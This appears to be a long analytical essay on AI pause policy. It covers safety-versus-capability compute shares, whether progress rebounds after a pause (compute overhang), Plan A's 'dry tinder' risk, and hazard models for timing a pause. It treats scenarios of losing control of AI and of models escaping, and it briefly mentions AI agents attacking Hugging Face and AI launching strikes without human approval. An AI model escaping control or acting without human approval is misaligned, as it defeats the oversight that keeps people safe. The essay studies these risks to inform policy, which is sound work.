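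This seems to contradict the AI Futures Project, whose example gives customers 70 percent of compute and capability research 5 percent. But Gan finds that when research takes more than about 64 percent, capability research should give up compute however much customers could use, because each cut then causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That includes free users and internal use, so its research share could be below 64 percent. OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025. Gan concludes that Anthropic should get the compute for extra safety work by slowing capability research.

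The same is true of a more ambitious safety programme. Each further cut to customers' services hurts them more than the last, so once the programme would require cutting more than about 30 percent of those services during takeoff, taking the rest of the resources from capability research does less harm.

The result also depends on Gan's assumptions about what safety researchers need. His model assumes that half of what they learn requires no dedicated compute, for example because they can study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it to 25 percent speeds it up by 62 percent. If nine tenths of learning required no dedicated compute, slowing capability research would be the better choice however much customers could use. People who think safety research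 mainly needs time should therefore prefer a slowdown to a larger safety share.

Gan's advice to spend early is also in tension with the AI Futures Project's wish to save time for late in takeoff. In his model, safety compute should shrink relative to customers' compute as takeoff proceeds. The opposite can be true only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive by the end of takeoff, and even that might not be enough. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests a much larger gain since 2023, but nobody knows whether the next generations of models will bring another.

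A government might have to fix these shares before it knew how safety research worked. Gan tested 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety work did not advance capability, the fixed rule left the risk within 0.15 percentage points of the best comparable choice. Where safety work did advance capability, the gap could reach 5.9 points, partly because the government could have had more safety work done. A regulator would therefore benefit more from learning how much safety research helps capability than from learning whether its safety returns are weak.

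### What the companies did with their pauses

During their slowdowns in 2026, OpenAI moved resources to safety and overhauled its security, while Anthropic moved engineers to safety work and fixed thousands of security flaws. Much of this was security work, which makes it harder for a model to escape or be stolen but does little to make the next model better behaved.

It is also unclear how much compute went to safety. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute did, but the figure rests on best-effort labels for one week. The company runs its chips as a single pool and does not assess spending by workload, so Gan thinks it lacks the records an auditor would need. If 6 percent is typical, the AI Futures Project's 25 percent of all compute would be at least a fourfold increase.

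Others have set similarly high targets. In 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to align superintelligence over the next four years. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The White House accord that the leading companies signed in September sets no such target.

Nobody seems to have measured how much a month of pausing improves safety. Gan's model implies that each month of research with 5 percent devoted to safety lowers all later danger by about 8 percent, so the danger halves in about eight months. He chose that rate, rather than deriving it from observed research, to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that careful regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which he treats as the effect of a 12-month pause. If safety improved at less than about a sixth of that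 rate, slowing capability research would raise the risk in his model, because developers would spend longer at each dangerous level without learning enough to make up for it.

Testing the model would require tracking how companies use their compute, how fast capability improves, and how much particular safety work reduces the assessed risk. METR estimated the pace of Anthropic's capability progress after working inside the company for 11 weeks. No comparable estimate exists for Anthropic's safety research.

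## Whether progress would rebound after a pause (the overhang objection)

Critics such as Belrose expect trouble when a pause ends, even if every leading developer keeps to it and safety researchers use the time well. During the pause, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better training methods. Developers could then use all the accumulated chips and methods at once when the limits lift. The first new model would be much stronger than the last one before the pause, and nobody would have studied the models that would otherwise have come between them. These critics fear that people would lose control of AI because the new model would be far beyond anything they had learned to handle.

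The objection could be wrong in its prediction that capability will jump when training resumes, or in its judgment that a jump is worse than the same progress spread over several years.

### A two-year pause, worked through

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, if the last run before a pause used one unit of compute, the largest run without a pause would use 5 units after a year and 25 after two. If governments instead banned larger runs for two years while chip supply kept growing fivefold a year, a developer would have enough chips for a 25-unit run on the day the ban ended, but would never have trained a model with more than one unit.

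Better methods widen the gap. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, 25 units at the end of a two-year pause can train a model that would have taken 225 units at the start.

Chip supply may grow more slowly than the largest runs, because a developer can also enlarge a run by giving it a greater share of its chips. One of the developers of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model puts growth in the compute used for AI experiments at about threefold a year now, slowing to about twofold by 2030. The size of the jump depends heavily on this rate:

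| Chip supply during a two-year pause | Room for a jump in compute | The same, if methods also improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grows fivefold a year | 25 times | 225 times |
| Grows threefold a year | 9 times | 81 times |
| Grows twofold a year | 4 times | 36 times |
| Stops growing on the first day | none | 9 times |

The last row is slightly optimistic, because a developer could still enlarge a run by taking chips away from its customers, as it could today. The world has roughly 200 times as many frontier AI chips as Fithian thinks OpenAI used to train Astra, though no single company could gather them all.

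One critic of pausing arrived at a far larger figure for a three-year pause, about 33,000 times. The estimate assumed three new generations of Nvidia chips, each four times as good as the last (64 times in total), an equal gain from better methods, and spending that doubled every year (8 times in total). But Nvidia has released a new generation about every two years, which cuts the gain from chips to about 8 times. With methods improving threefold a year, the total falls to about 1,700 times. That is still very large, but at the growth rates in the first example, three years without a pause would have brought an increase of about 3,400 times.

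A developer also needs buildings and electricity. When Epoch AI wrote *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the largest AI supercomputer it knew of needed about 300 megawatts. A cluster ten times larger might hold more than a million chips and need over a gigawatt. Epoch AI's examples of projects that size take from two years, for a site in Texas, to four or five, for one of Meta's. It also estimates that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years.

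The size of the rebound depends on how many data centres companies build during the pause. If they stop building, developers might need two more years after it ends before they could attempt the largest training runs, and the rebound would look much like ordinary growth. If they keep building to serve customers, as most pause proposals would allow, the chips for those runs will be ready when the pause ends.

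### What decides the size of the jump

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) defines overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

**Catching up or resuming.** After a pause, developers might catch up as soon as they can to an underlying trend set by the world's chips and knowledge. Or progress might resume at its old speed, so that a two-year pause delays it by two years. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not know where. One way to think about this is to ask how good a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been. If it would have been much weaker than GPT-4, chips alone do not let developers leap ahead.

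Whether progress would rebound also affects the race objection to a company pausing alone. A company that can catch up fully loses its lead only during the pause and shortly afterwards, while one that cannot loses more of its lead but causes less of a jump in capabilities when it resumes. Critics who press both the overhang and race objections at full strength therefore rely on opposite assumptions about how progress works. However, even a temporary loss of the lead could matter if a rival built something dangerous in the meantime.

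Unused chips do no harm while a pause holds and nobody evades it. The danger is that the pause could end suddenly if the law expired, a court struck it down, or a government panicked about a foreign rival and repealed it. Stein-Perlman advised lawmakers to think in advance about what would replace a ceiling on training compute.

Better models lead to further progress by speeding up research, earning money for larger training runs, attracting investors and staff, and generating useful data. A pause would interrupt most of this, so developers would restart with less money, talent and experience than they would otherwise have had. They may also need practice with large runs. Stein-Perlman expected a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the developer had completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier.

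Suppose developers in the two-year example had to train a 5-unit model before a 25-unit one. If each run took four to six months, as Fithian estimates for Astra, the 25-unit model would arrive 8 to 12 months after the pause ended. Safety researchers would also have the 5-unit model to study before then.

This consideration has become more complicated since 2023, because developers now use their models for AI research. If a pause allowed this research, they could keep using existing models to improve the methods they would use once training resumed.

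**How bad a jump would be.** Stein-Perlman compared two years of steady progress with two years of none followed by two years' worth at once. He thought time was most valuable when models were close to being dangerous, because researchers would then have better systems to study and politicians might be more willing to act. A jump would leave less of that time. Smoother progress would also give governments and auditors a better chance to adapt.

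He still thought it "far too strong" to say that slowing AI would be bad because of an overhang. Some ways of slowing it, such as making compute more expensive or limiting the spread of ideas, create no overhang. He thought a cap on training compute was the policy most likely to create one, but that even this might not be a problem.

### Catching up is different from overshooting

Even a complete catch-up only returns developers to the curve they would have followed without a pause. It does not make dangerous AI arrive earlier. The table shows this for the two-year example, ignoring better methods, if AI becomes dangerous at 10 or 100 times the compute of the last model before the pause:

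| Compute at which AI becomes dangerous | No pause | Pause, then full catch-up | Pause, then the old rate of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 1.4 years | 2 years | 3.4 years |
| 100 units | 2.9 years | 2.9 years | 4.9 years |

With full catch-up, the pause delays the danger by about seven months in the first row and not at all in the second, but people lose warning. If the danger begins at 10 units, they would have had 1.4 years of steadily stronger models without a pause, whereas after a pause the first model anybody trains could be the dangerous one. If it begins at 100 units, they get two years to study the old model, then about ten months with models of 25 units or more.

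Researchers would therefore have to learn more about the old model during the pause than they would have from the models otherwise built in that time. If Amodei is right that current models are a "gold mine", this is more plausible than it was in 2023.

A pause would make dangerous AI arrive earlier only if it pushed progress beyond where it would have been without the pause. This could happen if researchers turned from building ever larger models to a new design that proved better. But that assumes the large developers are now neglecting a more productive line of research, despite having every reason to pursue it. Stein-Perlman doubted that staff would move so easily from scaling up models to inventing better methods. A more plausible danger is that chips become so cheap and widespread during the pause that many more developers can afford a dangerous training run when it ends.

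Belrose's warning about a jump is weaker if progress would have been sudden without a pause. If developers would have gone from automating research to superintelligence in 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's example, a pause would make takeoff faster only if they then used up the backlog in much less than 18 months. Building sites, installing chips, and training and testing models all take time, and some of these steps must be done in sequence.

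### Overhangs in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger, who used nuclear power to argue that ordinary regulation can hold back a technology, also looked for past rebounds. To count, a technology had to improve along a clear trend, be interrupted by something outside the field, and then return rapidly to the old trend because its main input had kept getting better. He searched 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, several hundred graphs in all, and also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed.

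He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry into other work. Engineers meanwhile developed the jet engine for aircraft, but ordinary buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed, but progress stopped again before the record quite reached its old trend.

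Fibre-optic cables fit the expected pattern better, with a pause followed by rapid growth back to the trend. But that pause came from within the field, because engineers had to make three changes at once to produce the next generation of cable, which took longer. Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, also seemed promising, since industry in general improved greatly in those years. Heninger could not find good data on the cost of alcohol, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which does not suggest that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper.

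Heninger suggested three reasons why rebounds are rare. First, governments seldom lift a ban completely. Scientists dropped their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, but the rules that replaced it were stricter than those before it. Second, a ban drives away investors and staff, and the staff are slow to return. Third, suppliers invest less in an input when they lose a major customer for it. Heninger expected AI progress after a pause to resume at a similar or slower rate, though he thought an overhang was worth considering.

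If governments rarely lift restrictions, as the first reason holds, a jump is unlikely, but Matthew Barnett's fear of a pause that never ends becomes more reasonable. The third reason is weaker for AI than it was in 2023, because people who use existing models would keep buying chips under a ban that covered only training. Chips could then keep improving, just as jet engines improved for aircraft while nobody was using them to break land speed records.

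A reader of Heninger's article on AI Impacts made a more basic objection. Most technologies advance through research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, but the main constraint on AI may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper. If so, most of Heninger's cases are a poor guide to AI. An overhang can also appear without any ban. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that the World Wide Web spread quickly because many people already had computers and modems. This does not contradict Heninger's finding, which concerns only rebounds after an interruption, but it does show how fast a technology can spread when its inputs are already in place.

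### What happens if chips stop as well

Stopping the growth of compute prevents much of the backlog from forming, and it may also slow research. A developer of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model used it to estimate how much research would slow. With the estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, as inputs, the model predicts that AI will fully automate coding in 2030 and that superintelligence will follow about 16 months later.

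If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, full automation of coding takes 12 years instead of three and arrives in 2039. Superintelligence then takes well over five more years. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, automation arrives in March 2031, about a year later than it otherwise would, and superintelligence takes about four more years.

The later halt achieves less because it stops new chips but lets developers keep the ones they have. By 2029 they would have many more chips and be much closer to automation.

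The long delay in the first run depends on how much researchers need compute. The developer estimates that ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive, while a hundred times as many programmers only makes it two or three times as productive. At the growth rates the model expects, more compute accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort. Without that growth in compute, better methods arrive perhaps half as fast on average. Training runs also stop growing, and the two effects together make progress about four times slower.

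These figures come from an unreleased version of the model and depend on judgments about research that are hard to check. They also assume that compute never starts growing again, so they do not show how large a rebound would follow a temporary halt. A sceptic in the same discussion thought that ending chip production worldwide would make superhuman AI take only 1.3 to 3 times as long to arrive, because enough chips already exist.

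Even the sceptic estimates that a pause would cause a delay. The runs also suggest that critics are right to distinguish pausing training from pausing compute. Pausing training leaves the backlog growing, while pausing compute limits both the backlog and the experiments that produce better methods.

### MIRI's answer

Some people have used the overhang to argue for building AI faster. They say that if developers always use most of the world's computing power to run the best models, no breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of much faster copies, so society has time to adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

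They expect abrupt changes even if hardware use grows smoothly. Human intelligence evolved gradually, but for other animals its effects arrived all at once. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover methods that let a thousand better systems run on the same chips. They think there is a lot of room for such savings, because a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

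Training also creates an overhang that racing does not prevent, because once a developer has finished a model, it can use the training chips to run copies. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but could run on about eight, so the training cluster alone could have run more than a thousand copies.

Their main reply is that alignment research needs steps that must happen in sequence, and producing stronger models sooner does not supply them. They also criticize Sam Altman for using the overhang argument in 2023 to justify OpenAI's speed and then rushing to build far more computing hardware. That criticism is fair, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

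Their reply is a good argument against racing, but it does less to reassure someone who wants a pause and worries about how it will end. If models can cross a threshold suddenly, having 25 times as many chips ready when they do could make the result harder to contain. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this risk because they do not want developers to resume until they know how to build superintelligence safely.

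### Ways to shrink the rebound

Governments can slow the growth of the backlog or control how quickly developers use it. The hardwired pause would slow its growth. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a contributor to the scenario proposed a milder version, in which research would continue but governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute. The contributor thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

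Scher and colleagues would restrict research but let factories keep making chips under inspection, which would shrink the backlog of methods more than the backlog of hardware. They would also require a departing country to disable its large clusters. This would help prevent the pause from ending suddenly, but only if the country complied with the treaty while leaving it.

Lifting the limits in stages controls how quickly developers use the backlog. In the two-year example, developers end the pause 25-fold below the old curve. If the ceiling then rose fivefold a year, they would stay two years behind the curve for as long as the ceiling applied. If it rose fivefold every six months, they would rejoin the curve two years after the pause ended, and researchers could test a model at each step. Regulators could hold the ceiling in place if a test went badly.

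Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, uses a ceiling like this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would advance AI in the early 2030s under a capability limit that they raised together at the same rate. They would stop in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the most talented humans, and use those systems to work on alignment. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030.

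Lifting a pause in stages works only if the authority behind the schedule survives. Companies with 25 times as many chips as the law lets them use in one training run would have a strong reason to lobby for a faster schedule, and a government worried about a rival might agree.

IFP, an American think tank, suggests that if automated AI research passes a danger threshold, policy should encourage companies to move compute and staff into serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer. The chips would earn money, and the safety work might make the eventual jump in capabilities less dangerous. But a company could still move the chips back to training.

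### The danger of chips built up under an agreement

The AI Futures Project's Plan A could create an overhang of its own. It slows the improvement of algorithms but lets the world build far more chips, partly so that developers can use safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in readable text. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls the extra compute "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed and countries returned to racing, the extra compute could easily leave the world in more danger than if nobody had slowed down.

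A co-author of Plan A estimates about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted for decades before the last one lapsed in 2026.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2030, the same rate as in the two-year example, and reach about 100 times its starting level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks each tenfold increase makes takeoff about five times faster. The paper therefore estimates that if the deal broke down in 2033, takeoff would run 25 times faster, so one that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, takeoff would run about 600 times faster and last less than a day.

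The second figure is hard to believe. In the LessWrong discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a reader pointed out that if researchers must wait a week for an experiment's result, more compute does not shorten the wait. To compress a year of progress into a day, an AI would have to avoid almost every such delay at once. But a takeoff several times faster than normal would still leave governments little time to respond.

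A pause would also create a backlog of methods. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the agreement could quickly adopt the banned ones. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to attempt this. China would have about half as much compute as the United States in 2040, compared with about a tenth before the deal.

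The AI Futures Project's main safeguard is to make the build-up reversible, one of the four principles Kokotajlo described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would need regular permission from the rival country to keep working. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own new data centres before the other could seize them, or the other would destroy them, and both would be left with an agreed stock of older compute.

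Forethought doubts that a country would destroy a rival's data centres over a breach. Detecting the breach could take days, by which time the violator might have finished its new model or copied it elsewhere. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would also expect to lose its own, so it would have a reason to hold back. Nuclear deterrence relies on this reluctance, but here it would undermine enforcement. The strikes would also have to destroy chip factories and much of both countries' new automated industry, or the violator could quickly rebuild. Forethought suggests that AI systems could launch the strikes without human approval, but people who worry about losing control of AI would have reason to object.

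A faster takeoff matters little to people who think catastrophe is nearly certain without a deal. But if the risk without a deal were 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented a sudden takeoff, the extra chips accumulated during a pause could make things much worse. The Plan A writer still thinks that even a crude slowdown, with harsh compute caps and no special provision for safety research, would probably be better than none. They put the chance of a great future at 20 percent without a slowdown, 50 percent with a crude ten-year one, and 95 percent if the world followed Plan A as written.

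Forethought would instead start by stopping growth in chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. The drawbacks are that secret projects can copy algorithms more easily than chips, and that more efficient models may be harder to understand. But governments could add compute later if they wanted more, whereas removing it would mean persuading companies to destroy very valuable data centres.

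## How the gains and losses add up, and when a pause should start

A rebound is only one of the drawbacks of waiting. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* splits the danger into two parts, which helps in weighing these drawbacks against what researchers learn. State risk is the danger of being in a particular situation, and it grows with the time spent there. Step risk is the danger of making a particular advance. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

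Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares state risks and step risks to the dangers of climbing a high mountain. A state risk is like the cold and thin air, which endanger a climber every day spent near the summit. A step risk is like the chance of a fall on each stretch climbed. Someone who climbs more slowly spends more days in the cold but still has to cover every stretch. In AI, agents like those that attacked Hugging Face are a state risk for as long as a developer runs them, and building a model stronger than any before it is a step risk.

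A pause postpones step risk, because developers will take the same steps afterwards. State risk continues throughout, because people go on using the existing models. If nobody learns anything during the pause, chips stop accumulating, and developers then resume at their old pace, the pause only lengthens the time the world spends with those models. If they carry a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each month, a 12-month pause then adds a risk of about 6 percent without reducing step risk.

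### Other dangers continue during a pause

Some state risk comes from sources other than AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity's survival, such as those from synthetic biology, so a delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if AI risk is high relative to all other risks combined, and to raise it if AI risk is relatively low.

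In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom credits Damon Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this trade-off. In Binder's model, the best time to build superintelligence is when another year of safety work would raise the odds of success by only the same proportion as a year of other dangers would lower them.

For example, suppose that superintelligence built today would have a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent. If all other dangers together carry a 0.2 percent risk of ending civilisation each year, waiting is well worth it. The gain from each further year shrinks as the risk from AI falls. After about 22 years, that risk is down to about 2 percent, and the gain from waiting no longer outweighs the risk from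 other dangers.

Bostrom counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average and so face roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. With that figure in place of 0.2 percent, the first year's gain only just matches its loss, so there is no reason to wait. The whole 22-year difference comes from whose deaths count. Bostrom planned a second analysis, of how to minimise the risk to humanity as a whole, but left it for future work.

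He also found that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour building superintelligence early, so people who are very optimistic or very pessimistic about alignment research can both want a short pause. With a starting risk of 50 percent and the same 2.5 percent annual chance of dying, waiting isn't worthwhile if safety work removes 1 percent of the risk each year. If it removes 10 percent, the best wait is about nine years. If it removes 90 percent, the work is nearly finished in less than two years, so a long wait is unnecessary.

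Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar reasoning to technology in general. Once any risky technology exists, stopping growth is no longer safe. Growth can bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) also say that faster growth shortens the time spent at each level of technology.

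The case for acceleration in that earlier version is about speeding up every sector at once. A pause on frontier AI would slow one risky technology while vaccine research and other protective work continued, though more slowly if that work depended on better AI. The argument is therefore stronger against halting technology in general than against pausing AI.

### When a month of waiting pays

Safety research can make waiting worthwhile because what researchers learn protects people from every later model as well as the present one. Gan compares three quantities:

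- A is the danger still ahead if nobody pauses.
- w is the danger of one more month with the current model.
- m is the fraction of all later danger that a month of safety research removes.

A short pause lowers the risk if

m × A > w.

A pause lowers risk only if the later risk that researchers remove exceeds the risk of waiting. Gan gives an example with m = 0.10, A = 0.8 and w = 0.02. A month's research removes 0.08 of later risk and waiting adds 0.02, for a net reduction of 0.06. If researchers learn nothing, m is zero and waiting only adds risk.

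These figures are hazards, which add up over time and can exceed 1. A total hazard of H means the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so 0.8 gives a 55 percent chance and 1.386 a 75 percent chance. For small values, hazard and probability are almost equal.

Doubling the estimates of both A and w leaves the inequality unchanged, so a higher estimate of risk does not by itself favour a pause, as the example of Ines and Tom showed. It matters more whether the danger lies in existing models or in models nobody has built. MIRI worries mainly about future models, so on its view A is very large and w is small, and a pause lowers the risk even if research is slow. Belrose put the total risk from alignment failure at 1 to 2 percent. If a month of research removed about 8 percent of that, waiting would lower the risk only if existing models carried less than about 0.13 percent risk a month.

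### An 18-month takeoff

Gan quantifies this using the 18-month takeoff from his work on agreements and safety compute. At full speed, that takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Compute again doubles every six months, with or without a pause.

In Gan's takeoff scenario, more chips and better AI models together make research 28 times faster by the end. The monthly hazard rises about 250-fold, from 0.0047 when takeoff begins to 1.20 when it ends. A month at that final rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the total risk comes in the last three months. Gan assumes that state risk and step risk contribute equally throughout.

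With the usual 5 percent of compute going to safety, m is 8.3 percent a month. Suppose developers pause for 12 months at the start and compute does not grow. Waiting a year with the first, fairly weak model adds only 0.018 to the total hazard, while a year of research cuts the rest from 1.386 to 0.493. The total is then 0.511, which means a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan chose m to produce the 40 percent figure, so it is not a finding. The first-month result is more interesting. The gain from waiting is then about 50 times the loss, so an early pause would still be worthwhile if safety research were far less productive than he assumes. That ratio depends on the first model being nearly harmless, which also follows from his inputs.

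### A pause that teaches nothing

If compute keeps growing, even a pause in which nobody learns anything can lower the risk in this model. The change in total hazard is

(months paused × monthly state risk of the current model) − (state risk avoided by passing through later levels faster).

Step risk drops out, because developers take the same steps either way.

The second term depends on how fast developers catch up. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every 12 months from chips alone. Suppose developers would reach some level of capability in month t without a pause. If they pause for 12 months from month s, before they have reached that level, they get there in month T, where

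2^(T/12) = 2^(t/12) + 2^(s/12).

For a pause at the very start, s is zero and the last term is 1:

| Month when developers reach a level at full speed | Month when they reach it after a 12-month pause at the start | Time spent near that level, compared with full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 50 percent |
| 6 | 15.3 | 59 percent |
| 12 | 19.0 | 67 percent |
| 18 | 23.2 | 74 percent |

The pause lasts a year, but takeoff ends only 5.2 months late. Developers go through the most dangerous stage, near the end, in about three quarters of the usual time. Waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard, and getting through that stage faster removes 0.201, so the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent.

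A later start adds more risk during the pause, because developers spend the year holding a more dangerous model, while the reduction in risk afterwards hardly changes. The two effects are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8. Any later start raises the overall risk, and a start in month 15 raises it by 7.7 points.

This argument for a pause is odd because the benefit comes from the same rebound that critics fear. It also depends on later models being much more dangerous than earlier ones. If all models carried the same state risk, an uninformative pause would raise total risk, since takeoff would end later with no offsetting benefit. Gan assumes that danger ends when takeoff does, so people who expect superintelligence to stay dangerous afterwards should give this benefit little weight.

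### If danger rises faster than speed

The rebound helps in this calculation only because step risk is assumed to be proportional to speed. A developer that moves twice as fast then faces twice the step risk each month for half as many months, so the total stays the same. But doubling the speed might more than double the monthly step risk, because developers would have less time to test each model and notice problems before starting on its successor.

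Gan accepts that catching up could then add risk, and notes that Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same exception to their case for growth. In a passage from their paper, reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they say that faster growth raises the risk from advances if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate is then limited, but it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists.

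Suppose step risk per month rises with the square of speed, so that doubling the speed doubles the risk of each step, and the rest of Gan's model stays the same. After a 12-month pause at the start, developers move twice as fast as they otherwise would through the first levels and about 35 percent faster through the last. This adds about 0.29 of step risk but saves only 0.20 of state risk. Under this assumption, a pause in which nothing is learned raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 78 percent.

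The exception matters much less if researchers use the year well. If all the compute freed from capability research goes to safety during the pause, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 20 percent when step risk is proportional to speed, and to about 24 percent when it rises with the square of speed. The overhang is therefore a more serious objection to a wasted pause of this length than to a productive one. In this example the stock of compute grows only fourfold while developers wait, so the conclusion does not extend to the hundredfold growth that Forethought expects in the first years of Plan A.

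### Starting too early and starting too late

A late start has two costs. The current model is already dangerous to hold, and researchers have less danger ahead of them to reduce. To see how fast these costs grow, suppose developers pause for 12 months, give the freed compute to safety, and then follow their original path exactly a year late instead of rushing to catch up. Gan's formula then gives:

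| Month in which the pause starts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 percent |
| 6 | 19 percent |
| 12 | 31 percent |
| 15 | 50 percent |
| 16 | 63 percent |
| 16.7 | 75 percent, the same as with no pause |

Half of the benefit disappears between months 12 and 16. Waiting would stop being worthwhile in month 15.9 if safety research got only its usual 5 percent of compute, and in month 14.8 if all the chips were used to serve customers.

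An early start has costs too, but Gan's simplest version leaves them out. Stronger models may teach researchers more, as Amodei thinks they have since 2023. Lessons from a weak model may also stop applying to a strong one. Gan tests both possibilities for the same 12-month pause:

| Safety research at the end of takeoff, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts in the best month |
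|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| 3 times as productive | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Equally productive | Half | 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| 3 times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

Research becoming more productive later is not enough reason to delay a pause, because knowledge gained at the start protects people for the whole of takeoff. Waiting helps noticeably only if early knowledge also fades, and then it gains about three points. If takeoff at full speed lasted 36 months, the best time to start in that case would be month 26, and waiting until then would gain about six points.

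On these numbers, starting somewhat too early gives up a few points, while starting too late can give up dozens. Nobody will know exactly when takeoff has begun or how long it will last, which favours an early start. "Early" here means early in takeoff, when AI can already do the engineering work of AI research. That is about when the AI Futures Project wants aggressive slowing to begin, and the table doesn't cover a pause years before it. A threefold difference may also be too small. If Amodei's comparison of older models with bacteria is fair, the gain from having better models to study could be many times larger.

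### How long to wait

In Gan's model, if the first month of a pause is worthwhile, so is the next, because each month of research shrinks the danger ahead and the danger of the current model by the same fraction, leaving their ratio unchanged. If developers return to their original path after a pause, the best choice is therefore either not to pause or to pause for as long as the lead over rivals allows. Gan assumes that lead is 12 months.

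In Binder's model, a pause has a stopping point because other dangers continue in the meantime and research into AI does nothing to reduce them. Adding such dangers to Gan's example gives a stopping point there too. At the start, a month of waiting with the usual safety research reduces hazard by a net 0.117, and the reduction shrinks by about 8 percent each month after that. The stopping point comes when the monthly reduction falls to the monthly risk from other dangers. That takes about five years under Alexander's worry of a more than 50 percent chance of ruin in a century without advanced AI, and about eight years under Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. For a person who counts only deaths among people now alive, it takes a little under four years.

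These durations are probably too long, because they assume that researchers keep learning at the same rate from one AI system for years. But all three are far longer than the 12 months that rivals would allow in the model. If the model's estimate of AI risk is right, competition would end a pause well before the other dangers outweighed its benefits.

### Promising both a risk limit and a finishing date

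Gan asks when a government can promise, without knowing how productive safety research will be, both that danger will never exceed a monthly ceiling and that the country will not fall behind a rival. His ceiling, which is close to the AI Futures Project's example, is a hazard of about 0.05 a month for three companies together, or roughly 1.6 percent per company. His deadline allows no level of capability to arrive more than 12 months late.

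Without any safety research, operating the model at the end of takeoff would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, even before counting step risk. Researchers would have to halve that danger about 5.8 times. If all compute went to safety research, and that research were as productive as Gan assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months and the work about 17 months. With the extra year, 30 months are available. If research is less than about 57 percent (17/30) as productive as he assumes, no rule can satisfy both promises. Changing the order of the work or the date of the pause does not help, because there is not enough time to learn what the last model requires.

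That limit is generous because it doesn't account for building the models. Gan finds a simple policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of his assumed value. Under this policy, all compute goes to safety research on the first model for a year, and developers then follow the original path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so they need only an eighth of it to keep up the old pace, and safety research gets the rest. Between 57 and 69 percent, he does not know whether any policy would work.

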